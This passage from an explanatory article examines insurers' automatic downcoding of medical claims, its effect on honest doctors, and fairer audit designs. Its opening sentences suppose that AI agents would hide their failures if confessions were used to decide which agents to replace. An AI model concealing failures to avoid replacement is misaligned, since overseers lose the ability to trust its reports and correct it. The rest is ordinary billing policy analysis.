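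The method depends on keeping the two rewards separate. If a company uses confessions to decide which agents to replace, agents again have a reason to hide their failures. Hospitals have never had an equivalent, because a hospital that reports its own billing error normally has to repay the money.

### When audits cut valid claims

The hospitals that complain about downcoding are also objecting to auditing by software, because it can cut valid claims along with inflated ones. In October 2025, for example, the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to DHI.

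The objection is sound when an insurer cuts payments before reviewing the evidence. Suppose a practice bills 100 visits at level 4, but 20 should have been level 3. At the old price difference of $35, the overpayment is $700. An insurer that lowers all 100 visits by one level saves $3,500. If each appeal costs $50 in staff time, the practice won't contest a $35 cut even when it would win.

Such a rule also underpays doctors who bill honestly. They are paid for level 3 when they bill a level 4 visit, while a doctor who bills a level 3 visit as level 4 receives the correct payment. Over time, this gives honest doctors a reason to inflate their bills.

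Checking every claim properly would avoid this, but it would take a lot of work. The American Hospital Association describes a Medicare programme that reviews 100% of claims from certain rehabilitation hospitals. Reviewers approve a very high share of them, and the programme has led to no fraud case in more than two years. The association represents the hospitals under review, and the high approval rate could partly mean that the reviews deter bad claims. Still, a random sample of a few hundred claims would have shown how common errors were with a fraction of the effort.

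An insurer could answer most of the objection by reading the evidence before it cuts a payment, correcting codes that are too low as well as those that are too high, and covering the provider's costs when it loses an appeal. The recovery audits already had some of these safeguards. Auditors corrected underpayments and earned no commission on money that a hospital won back. Hospitals still filed a great many appeals, so fairer rules alone may not end the dispute. Nobody has yet tested whether insurers would make fewer wrongful cuts if they had to pay for them.
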